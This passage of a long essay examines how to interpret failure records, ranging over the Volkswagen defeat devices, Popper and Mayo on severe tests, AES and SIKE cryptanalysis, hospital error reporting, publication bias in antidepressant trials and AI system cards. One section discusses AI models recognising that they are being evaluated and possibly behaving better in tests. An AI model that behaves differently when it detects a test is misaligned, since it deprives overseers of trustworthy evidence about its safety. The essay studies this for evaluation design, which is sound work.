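This gap isn't necessarily a defect, because the real queries came from ordinary users, while people who write harmful test requests are trying to imitate attackers. Kaur acknowledges that a test could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. Similarity between texts is also only a rough guide to risk, given how much difference Angell and colleagues found an innocuous rewording can make. Still, the measurements show that applying a clean result on these tests to ordinary use requires a separate argument.

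### Subjects that recognise a test

Ariane 5's engineers could have tested the dangerous situation by including the right flight path. But better coverage doesn't help if a system can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected an official test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number at about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure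 to detect a test. These inputs closely matched the conditions of the federal test.

A car with this software would pass the laboratory test whether or not it was clean on the road, so a pass was no evidence that it was. Similarly, a catch in Sober's fishing net was no evidence about small fish.

Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). They put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on California routes chosen for their varied driving conditions. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found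 elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) gives the excess as a factor of 15 to 35 for one and 5 to 20 for the other.

The EPA issued its first violation notice in September 2015, and a week later it announced that it would start screening cars for such software. In November it issued a second notice, about larger diesel engines from model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen then told the agency that the software had been in all its American cars with those engines since 2009.

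An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one conversation of each kind, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time.

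Some tests of more recent models are hard to interpret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The model often said it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether its aims matched what its developers intended.

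A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently, and it may notice one without mentioning it. But if it does behave better in the tests it recognises, a clean record can be much weaker evidence, even if it fails to recognise some of them. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of a certain type of request. If it behaves the same in tests, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. If it recognises 90 per cent of the prompts as tests and always refuses those, the chance is 59 per cent.

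Adding different kinds of tests may not help much. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can show only how it behaves under that strategy. A positive control, in which testers check their procedure on a model known to have a dangerous capability, can also mislead. Even if the procedure brings out that capability 90 per cent of the time, it will work less well on the model they want to judge if that model is better at recognising tests.

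The Singapore Consensus suggests removing the cues that give a test away, making tests harder to game and watching for suspicious behaviour during them. It also warns that nobody yet knows how reliably future systems will recognise even well-designed tests. The Volkswagen case is a reason to measure behaviour in real use as well, but those measurements may come too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

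### Popper and Mayo on severe tests

Karl Popper made the difficulty of tests central to his philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of successes can prove a general theory, but it can gain what he called corroboration by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Someone who only looks for agreement with a theory will usually find some, so finding it doesn't corroborate the theory.

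In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper offered a measure of a test's severity. Let e be the result, h the theory and b everything people already accept:

severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b)

A test is severe if the theory predicts a result that people would not otherwise expect. Ariane 4's flights were a very weak test of the claim that the software would work on Ariane 5. The failure that occurred on Ariane 5 would not have occurred on Ariane 4's flight path whether or not the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.

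Popper insisted that corroboration is only a report on how a theory has done so far. It doesn't make the theory probable or show that it will do well in future. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that this leaves no reason to base a practical decision on a well-corroborated theory instead of an untested one. An evaluator choosing between A and B faces the same problem, because the choice depends on how the methods will perform.

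Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's demand for severe tests but made severity depend on how often a test would detect an error. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data are not evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of showing the claim was false even if it was. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false.

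For n independent trials without a failure, the severity with which the claim "the failure rate is below p" has passed is

severity = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the chance that a method with a failure rate of exactly p would have failed at least once. If testers notice only a fraction d of the failures, p becomes d × p. The table applies this to B's 200 clean trials.

| Claim about B's failure rate | Severity if testers notice every failure | Severity if they notice one in ten |
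|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | 95% | 26% |
| Below 0.5% | 63% | 10% |
| Below 0.1% | 18% | 2% |
| Below 0.012%, A's recorded rate | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The top left figure restates B's upper bound. The severity falls quickly further down the column, and the claim that B is better than A has hardly been tested.

Bayesians such as Colin Howson object that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 new methods, an unreliable method had a 90 per cent chance of a recorded failure, so if a method has a clean record, the claim that it is reliable has passed a test with a severity of 90 per cent. But so few of the methods were reliable to begin with that only about 9 per cent of those with clean records were reliable.

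Mayo replies that the 9 per cent is the chance of drawing a reliable method at random from that group, and doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a particular method. In one of her examples, a student does very well in a demanding set of exams but comes from a town where few students are ready for university. She thinks his hometown is no reason to treat his marks as poor evidence that he is ready.

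Her reply is persuasive about what the exams show, but less so about what to do next. In this example, a regulator who approved every method with a clean record would approve about ten unreliable methods for every reliable one. The Bayesian calculation already takes severity into account, because an unreliable method is less likely to get a clean record on a more severe test. It also includes how common reliable methods are, which severity leaves out. But when people can't agree on a prior, an evaluator can still ask whether an unreliable method would probably have failed.

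A severe test is also different from a harsh one. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a campaign in which skilled testers keep adapting their attacks to a model's answers. The campaign produces harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so it is 9 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A passive test with fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence if unsafe models produced harmful output on 0.1 per cent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 per cent. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. An evaluator therefore needs testers to publish how often their attacks succeed against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

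### Two encryption methods

Cryptographers can't calculate severity in this way, because nobody knows how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. They have to judge from who tried to break a method and how far those people got.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it in 2000 from 15 candidates after a public competition in which cryptographers tried to break the entries. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, was meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. AES and SIKE do different jobs, but their records make a useful comparison.

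AES has many recorded failures. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 for the version with a 128-bit key, and researchers have published attacks on versions with fewer rounds. In 2009, Biryukov and Khovratovich described an attack on the full version with a 256-bit key, but it requires a user to encrypt data under several keys whose relationship the attacker has chosen, which sound systems don't allow. In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on the full 128-bit version that takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. At a billion billion steps a second, the attack would take almost three trillion years.

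SIKE was based on a scheme David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. For 11 years nobody published a serious attack on the version its designers proposed. On 5 July 2022, NIST moved SIKE into another round of its competition for quantum-resistant methods. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack that recovered a key from the smallest official version in about an hour on one processor core.

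The partial attacks on AES were a reason to trust it, because they showed that capable people were looking and could find very small weaknesses. Researchers who will publish an attack that saves only three quarters of an impossible amount of work would presumably also have published a much better one if they had found one. The partial attacks therefore act somewhat like a passed positive control for attacks of the same kind. An evaluator who only counted published attacks in June 2022 would have ranked SIKE above AES.

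A partial attack on an algorithm can be followed by a full one, as happened with MD5. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and it should be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. In 1996, Hans Dobbertin found such a collision in one component of MD5, and in 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in the whole algorithm. The attacks on AES look more reassuring because they have made so little progress. By 2000, researchers had published attacks on 7 of the 10 rounds of the 128-bit version. Leurent and Pernot improved on such attacks in 2021 but still reached only 7 rounds.

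SIKE's record also included a warning from work on its variants. SIKE required users to publish extra information about their secret keys. In 2017, Christophe Petit used this kind of information to attack variants with unusual settings, though not SIKE itself. Castryck and Decru's attack relied on the same kind of information. Still, it would be unfair to call the break obvious in advance, since NIST's experts had just kept SIKE in the competition. AES could also be broken by an idea that nobody has tried.

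### What scrutiny has to be like

Most people who examined SIKE apparently lacked the knowledge that the attack depended on. It used a theorem about elliptic curves that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, and few cryptographers worked with that part of geometry. They did have access and an incentive. SIKE's designers had published the full specification and code, and in 2021 Microsoft offered 50,000 dollars to anyone who could break a small version, which Castryck and Decru's program later did in minutes. An evaluator should therefore ask what the people who examined a method knew, as well as how many there were.

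A method's age is a poor measure of how much effort has gone into testing it. A design may have been public for ten years while only a handful of people spent more than a few weeks on it. Far more people have worked on AES, which has been public since 1998. But repeating an approach adds less than trying a new one, for the same reason that paraphrases of one prompt add less than independent prompts.

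People also look harder for failures when they gain from finding them. A cryptographer who breaks a well-known cipher becomes famous, while an engineer who finds a fault late in a project may delay the project. Ariane 5's reviews included external experts and all the major partners, but nobody noticed that the tests left out the flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that reviews include people from outside the project and that reviewers examine the arguments themselves instead of checking that verifications had been done. Defences meant to stop altered pictures from fooling image classifiers have often passed their designers' own tests and then failed when independent researchers attacked them.

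People with a strong incentive to find a failure don't always have an incentive to publish it. An intelligence agency that could break AES would have good reason to keep the attack secret. The absence of a published attack is therefore better evidence that academic cryptographers can't break AES than that such an agency can't.

Testers with little access may miss failures that others can find. An emissions inspector who can only measure exhaust in a laboratory is less likely to find Volkswagen's software than one who can read the code or drive the car on the road. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe how testers of AI models can examine a version without the safeguards that make it refuse requests, give the model tools, or slightly alter its internal workings. A model that still does nothing dangerous has passed a more severe test. They add that the worst behaviour anyone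 finds is usually still a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In one recent competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use.

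## Which failures get recorded and published

Suppose that hospital units X and Y each handled 10,000 cases, and that X recorded 30 medication errors and Y recorded 5. If X records 90 per cent of its errors and Y only 10 per cent, X's staff made about 33 errors and Y's made 50. Y's true error rate is one and a half times X's, although its recorded rate is only a sixth of X's. Y would still have the higher true rate if it recorded any share of its errors fewer than 15 per cent.

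These percentages combine the chance that someone notices an error with the reporting rate, the share of noticed errors that people write down. Positive controls and planted faults can show how often testers notice errors. The reporting rate depends partly on whether the people who notice an error want others to know about it.

### Hospital units with better leaders recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer medication errors. In a 1996 study, she found that they had more errors on record (summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*).

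For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. The rate of harmful or potentially harmful errors they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days across the units. Staff separately answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager. Edmondson ranked the units on each measure and compared the rankings, so a correlation of 1 meant the same order and 0 meant no relationship. Error rates had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the manager coached the staff and 0.76 with how well people thought the unit performed.

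Staff with good managers were probably more willing to reveal errors, rather than more prone to making them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. Adverse drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how people rated the unit. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

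The manager of the most open unit considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

Eight units is a small sample, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate errors made from errors detected. She could only speculate that open units make fewer errors and report more of the ones they make. If she was right about reporting, the units that most need to improve may be the least likely to report their errors.

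Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) studied many more hospitals in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysing nearly 400,000 reports that hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, filed in 2011. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The regulator of English hospitals was already using reporting rates to assess them.

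Reporting rates had almost no correlation with death rates adjusted for patients' age and illnesses (−0.01) or with patients' opinions of their care (0.09). Trusts where more staff said they had recently seen an incident didn't file significantly more reports. Trusts filed more reports where staff said the trust encouraged reporting (0.26), and fewer where staff said it punished the people involved in incidents (−0.18).

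All of these correlations are weak, and a hospital's death rate is a crude measure of its safety, because very few incidents kill anyone. Of the 5.9 million reports filed over about a decade, 70 per cent described incidents without harm and 0.9 per cent described severe harm or death. Still, the reporting rate is a poor basis for ranking hospitals, because it is unrelated to deaths, to patients' opinions and even to how many incidents staff say they see. Howell and colleagues advise against using it to assess safety. Their results also don't support the opposite rule, that hospitals with more reports are safer.

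The same problem affects comparisons over time. English hospitals filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, and nearly 1.1 million in a single year by 2013. Howell and colleagues attribute the increase to governments' emphasis on patient safety and to staff's willingness to report. Treating reports as a count of failures would instead suggest that hospitals had become dozens of times more dangerous in a decade.

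Even then, much probably went unreported. *Organisational reporting and learning systems* cites a common estimate that care harms about one hospital patient in ten, and that up to half of these cases may be preventable. In 2011, English hospitals reported fewer than two cases of harm per 100 admissions. If the estimate holds for England, reports covered perhaps a sixth of all harmful events, or a third of the preventable ones. These figures are rough because the two sources define harm differently.

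### Measuring the reporting rate

To correct for unreported failures, an evaluator needs a second source of information about them. Suppose auditors read the charts of a random sample of Y's patients and find 40 errors, of which 4 are also in Y's record. The reporting rate is then about 10 per cent, and Y's 5 recorded errors imply about 50 in total.

With only 4 matches, however, the reporting rate could plausibly be from 3 to 24 per cent, so Y's true total could be from about 21 to 180. The auditors would have to read many more charts to be confident that Y is worse than X. They would also miss any error that left no trace in the charts.

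The mix of entries can provide an easier clue to what a record leaves out. Minor incidents are usually far more common than serious ones, so a record that lists several deaths but no near misses probably comes from people who don't write down near misses. The mix also depends on who files the reports. Howell and colleagues found that the odds of a report being about a death were three times as high when a clinician filed it, while pharmacies filed an especially large share of the reports about incidents that caused no harm.

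Counts of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) can mislead in the same way. Suppose one company pays outsiders to find flaws in its program and announces each one it repairs, while a competitor repairs flaws quietly in routine updates. The first company will have the longer list even if the two programs are equally secure. Companies also count differently, so ten related flaws may appear as ten entries or as one.

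### Trials that never reached the journals

A failure can be recorded and still be unknown to the people who need to hear about it. Drug trials provide unusually good evidence of this because a company that wants a drug approved in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, favorable or not. Researchers can then compare the complete set with what journals published.

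In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and four colleagues examined which trials of 12 antidepressants were published. The FDA had reviewed 74 trials with 12,564 patients. It considered a trial positive if the drug clearly did better than a placebo on the main measure chosen in advance.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published | Total |
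|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published report would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent), while the FDA found them in 38 of 74 (51 per cent). Journals carried positive reports of 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive and 11 of the 36 that it did not, so a trial that the FDA considered positive was only about three times as likely to have a positive report in a journal.

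The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the journals overstated their benefit by 32 per cent overall and by 11 to 69 per cent for individual drugs. A negative trial doesn't prove that a drug is useless, since a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether the researchers and companies had never submitted the missing results or the journals had rejected them.

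The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, as Sparks (2009) recounts in *Prying Open the File Drawer*. In Rosenthal's worst case, a treatment has no effect, and journals publish the 5 per cent of studies that find one by chance while the other 95 per cent stay in researchers' drawers. There would then be 20 studies for every published success. Far fewer hidden trials were enough to distort the antidepressant record, partly because 11 trials looked better in the journals than they were.

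Selection could also explain B's clean record. If B's failure rate were 1.5 per cent, the upper bound, it would have a 5 per cent chance of no failures in 200 trials. But if B's developer ran ten such batches and published the best one, the chance of at least one clean batch would be about 40 per cent. The upper bound is valid only if the evaluator would have seen the results however they turned out.

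Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 that way. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15 (47 per cent). For the older drugs, the researchers now put that share at 4 of 37 (11 per cent). The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs. When the researchers included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

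The averages combine drugs with very different publication records. For the two newest, every trial appeared in a journal with the result the FDA had found. For vilazodone, the FDA counted two of seven trials as positive, and the researchers found published reports of only those two.

Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, were published only in an article that combined them and reported a positive result. Pooling the FDA's figures for the two trials would not have produced a statistically significant benefit. The article's analysis produced one by departing from the method chosen beforehand for handling patients who dropped out. The abstract highlighted the combined result, and the separate negative results began on the fifth page of the results section.

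Turner and colleagues conclude that reporting has improved but remains biased. Their evidence covers only four drugs, and one company's policy can determine what happens to all its trials. They also studied only whether the drugs worked. Information about harm may be less complete, since they had previously found that published reports of serious adverse events in the older trials were often incomplete and did not match the FDA's records.

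### What silence shows about someone with a reason to hide

If a developer would publish good results and hide bad ones, an evaluator can learn from the developer's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument that hiding should not work at all.

Suppose sellers offer products whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 50, so every seller with a product above 50 would gain by proving it. The remaining products would then average 25, so every seller with a product above 25 would gain by speaking up. This continues until only sellers of the worst products are silent. Economists call this process unravelling. A sensible buyer who knows that sellers reason this way will treat silence as proof of the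 lowest quality.

The argument assumes that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered two theories of why managers still withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One is that shareholders may not know whether the manager has any such information, so a manager who withholds bad news can appear to have no news.

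In the example, suppose only 80 per cent of sellers know how good their product is. Unravelling now stops at a quality of 31. Buyers expect 31 from a silent seller because some silent sellers don't know their product's quality, and those sellers' products average 50. Sellers who know their product is worse than 31 therefore do better by staying silent. If only 20 per cent of sellers know, unravelling stops at 47, and nearly half of the informed sellers can hide their product's quality by staying silent.

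The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose that 30 per cent of methods have a serious flaw, that a test always reveals it, and that developers publish every clean result and hide every failure. Let t be the share of developers who test, and suppose that developers of good and bad methods are equally likely to do so. A flawed method always leads to silence, and a sound one only if its developer never tested it. Therefore

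P(flawed | silence) = 0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − t)]

If 80 per cent of developers test their methods, the absence of a published result raises the probability of a flaw from 30 to 68 per cent. If 20 per cent test, it rises only to 35 per cent. The last column of the table shows what happens when developers publish only half of their clean results, perhaps because nobody has time to write them up.

| Developers who test | Probability of a flaw after silence, if they publish every clean result | If they publish half of them |
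|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% | 42% |
| 20% | 35% | 32% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% |

The absence of published results suggests failure most strongly in a field where nearly everyone tests their methods and publishes good results. An evaluator who doesn't know how common testing is can't tell how much suspicion a particular absence warrants.

A published clean result is very different from silence, although neither adds a failure to the record. Suppose that 30 per cent of methods are flawed, that 80 per cent of developers test their methods and publish only clean results, and that the test misses one flaw in ten. A method with a published clean result then has about a 4 per cent chance of being flawed, while a method whose developer publishes nothing has a 66 per cent chance. If the evaluator groups both kinds together as having "no recorded failures", the chance that a method in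 the group is flawed is still 30 per cent, because the group includes every method when developers never publish failures.

People don't always draw these conclusions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments that tested the theory. One participant had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, who then had to act. Informed participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected the other person to be trusting, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence, so hiding bad news worked better than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies.

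A simple laboratory game may exaggerate how much professional evaluators would trust, but its participants trusted too much when they got no repeated feedback, and evaluators of rare failures seldom get any. Someone who approves ten methods with undisclosed flaws may not see any of them fail for years. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure advises policymakers to help customers understand what nondisclosure means.

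When no results are published, an evaluator can also ask the developer whether anyone tested the method and what they found. A refusal to answer is less likely to have an innocent explanation than an absence of published results. An answer may still be false, as AECL's apparently was when the physicist in Tyler asked about other overdoses.

### What penalties do to the record

The people who judge methods also influence what others record about them. If evaluators always choose the method with no recorded failures, developers gain from every failure they leave out.

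Suppose the hospital begins to punish staff in unit X for each recorded error. They become more careful and make 30 errors in the next 10,000 cases instead of 33, but now report only 30 per cent of them. The record falls from 30 errors to 9. Managers see a 70 per cent improvement, but the real improvement is about 10 per cent. Staff now leave 21 errors unreported, compared with about 3 before.

*Organisational reporting and learning systems* describes fear of punishment as a fundamental barrier to reporting. Howell and colleagues found lower reporting rates in punitive trusts, which fits this, although a correlation of −0.18 doesn't show that punishment caused the lower rates.

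Someone who cares only about avoiding punishment will report an error if

penalty for reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

If one in 20 hidden errors is discovered, the penalty for hiding an error must be more than 20 times the penalty for reporting it for reporting to carry the lower expected penalty. A hospital can meet this condition by penalizing honest reports very lightly, or by auditing charts to find more hidden errors. Very large penalties for hiding may work less well, because they give a person who has already hidden an error even more reason to keep it hidden.

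Removing every penalty also has a drawback, since punishment prevented about three errors in the example. A hospital can try to keep some of that benefit by punishing concealment and recklessness but not ordinary mistakes, provided its staff trust it to apply the distinction fairly. Other measures may also encourage reporting. In Howell and colleagues' survey data, reporting rates were somewhat higher in trusts where staff said that the trust kept reports confidential, told them about incidents and explained what had changed as a result.

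An evaluator choosing between A and B should therefore not automatically count A's 12 recorded failures against it. If A's developer publishes every failure and B's developer publishes none, preferring B for its clean record rewards B's developer for not publishing and gives other developers a reason to do the same.

### Registering tests and requiring reports

If developers must register a test publicly before they run it, they cannot pretend that it never happened. Under the assumptions in the first column of the table, an evaluator who sees a registered test but no result can conclude that the method is flawed. Without a register, the lack of a reported result implied only a 68 per cent chance that the method was flawed. Registration also reveals how many batches of trials a developer ran. If the entry specifies the main measure and the method of analysis, readers can spot a change like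 the one in the desvenlafaxine article.

The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of their results.

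Turner and colleagues think that these rules probably did much to improve the reporting of antidepressant trials, but that lawsuits and publicity about hidden trials might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Compliance is also poor. Many journals that require registration still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all, and when Turner and colleagues wrote, the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines accrued under the law.

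Registration doesn't oblige a journal to accept an unwelcome result. Under a newer model called Registered Reports, reviewers judge the question and methods before the study is done, and the journal provisionally agrees to publish without knowing the result. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few leading medical journals did.

A legal duty to report failures can help only with failures that someone notices, so it would not have covered the Tyler overdose while the staff suspected an electric shock. Who receives the reports also matters. The FDA knew about the negative antidepressant trials while doctors were reading mostly about positive ones.

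A duty to report flaws without a duty to test for them can give developers a reason not to test. In the earlier example, suppose a law forces every developer who finds a flaw to publish it, and everyone obeys. Silence then means only that the developer never tested, and the probability of a flaw stays at 30 per cent. But a developer who expects bad news can avoid publishing it by not testing, and once evaluators know that, silence becomes suspicious again. Drug regulation avoids this problem because a company can't get a drug approved without running trials.

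### What AI developers publish about their tests

Developers of AI models usually publish safety results in a system card or model card, a document released with a new model. Kaur reviewed nine of these documents for the information a reader would need to interpret a result of zero failures. Only one measurement across all nine came with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents included the correlation between results on similar prompts. Kaur calls this review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so the counts may change.

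To fill these gaps, Kaur proposes a standard form for each type of harm, listing the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the upper bound and how often the procedure succeeds in a positive control. Developers should already have nearly all of this data when they run the test. Kaur also recommends that, before deciding whether to release a model, they register the types of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and the criteria for release.

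Public reporting on third-party audits has similar gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that it varies widely between developers, and even between models from the same developer. System cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods, although some testing organisations and developers publish more details. Some analyses find that the quality of reporting has declined over time.

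*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes questions that would expose selective reporting. Evaluators would say whether they had tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the published results came from a version other than the one released. They would also explain any legal or strategic limits on what they could publish, and how they dealt with the risk that unfavourable results would go unpublished.

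Some test plans have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model on the questions or an attacker could learn from them. *Evaluation Cards* mentions cryptographic commitments as one solution. Before the test, the evaluators publish a short fingerprint of the plan, computed with an algorithm that, unlike MD5, nobody has broken. When they later show the plan to an auditor, the auditor can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has rewritten it to suit the results. The auditor still can't tell whether they also prepared other plans, unless they have to register every plan in one place.

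*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much to publish when outside evaluators review a developer's work from within the company. The evaluators could publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Publishing nothing carries the least risk for the developer, but outsiders can't judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions, and the developer faces no public pressure to address serious concerns. Publishing a limited amount may make developers more willing to take part without hiding the reviews entirely.

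Sometimes the parties to a review publish only a statement that it took place. How much an outsider can infer from that statement depends on when the parties agreed to publish nothing more. If they agreed before the review began, they would have issued the same statement whatever the evaluators found, so outsiders can learn nothing about the findings from it. If the developer could choose after seeing the findings, outsiders know that it had something to disclose, which rules out Dye's innocent explanation for silence, that there was nothing to disclose. An evaluator should therefore ask for both the terms of the agreement and its date.

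## What knowing a failure makes possible

People who prefer a method with recorded failures often argue that they can plan for those failures. A ferry company that knows its radar misses small wooden boats in heavy rain can post a lookout in that weather. A company whose radar has a clean record may have the same problem without knowing when it needs a lookout. The argument depends on people knowing about most of the method's failures, being able to recognise in advance when one is likely, and being able to do something about it.

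Most of the failures may still be unknown. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students fixed the faults they found, and each program then passed 200 random test cases. A million further tests exposed another 45 faults across the 27 programs.

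People may also be unable to tell when a known fault will cause a failure. In one student's program, a function sometimes finished without setting its result, so it returned whatever happened to be in that part of memory. The result was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others, and no one could have predicted which from the radar data alone.

In other cases people can predict a failure but have no good response. Suppose a landing aid for rescue helicopters fails in thick fog. The crew can see the fog, but that is when they most need the aid, and the patient may die if the helicopter stays on the ground.

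The benefit of planning is therefore a product of three fractions:

share of failures prevented = share already known × share recognised in time × share that the response prevents

Good-Turing estimation suggests that about 7 of method A's next 12 failures will come from modes nobody has seen, and 5 from known ones. If A's users recognise 80 per cent of the known triggers in time, and their response works 90 per cent of the time, planning prevents about 30 per cent of A's failures and lowers its failure rate from 12 to about 8.4 in 100,000. This improvement is small compared with the uncertainty about B.

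### Explained and unexplained failures

People can plan best for a failure when they understand its mechanism. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake in deciding whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, a smaller circle can contain them.

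Suppose two points are 8 kilometres apart and the third is 1 kilometre to the side of their midpoint. The points fit inside a circle with a radius of 4 kilometres, but the circle through all three has a radius of 8.5. If the specified radius is 6 kilometres, the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit. An engineer who understands this knows that the mistake matters exactly when the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees and the specified radius lies between those of the two circles. The engineer can then estimate how often that happens in real radar data.

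An unexplained failure may be one instance of a much wider problem. In Tyler, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, so nobody could tell which treatments were safe.

Knowing what caused a failure can also lower the upper bound on the failure rate. If B had failed once in its 200 trials, the upper bound would be about 2.35 per cent. Suppose engineers then showed that this failure happens only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 uses. It would add at most 0.01 percentage points to B's failure rate, and the upper bound for all other failures would be 1.5 per cent, since none occurred in the trials. But the evaluator should be suspicious of that explanation, because testers had only about a 2 per cent chance of meeting such a rare situation in 200 trials. The situation may be more common than the engineers think, or they may have found only one of several triggers.

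A correct explanation of why a method fails may not be enough to predict how often it fails. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs omitted the same case from their check of whether three points lie on a straight line. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other because it interacted differently with the rest of each program. Engineers therefore have to work out the consequences of a shared mistake separately for each program.

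### How much testing a repair should cost

Developers can repair a fault once they know about it. But the repaired method is partly new, and the earlier trials tested the old one. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered how much more testing the repaired method should have to pass.

The question arose with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The power company wanted to show with 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, the company would have to repair the fault and test again. One proposal was to repeat the same test from the beginning, which seemed cautious because it gave no credit for the demands before the failure.

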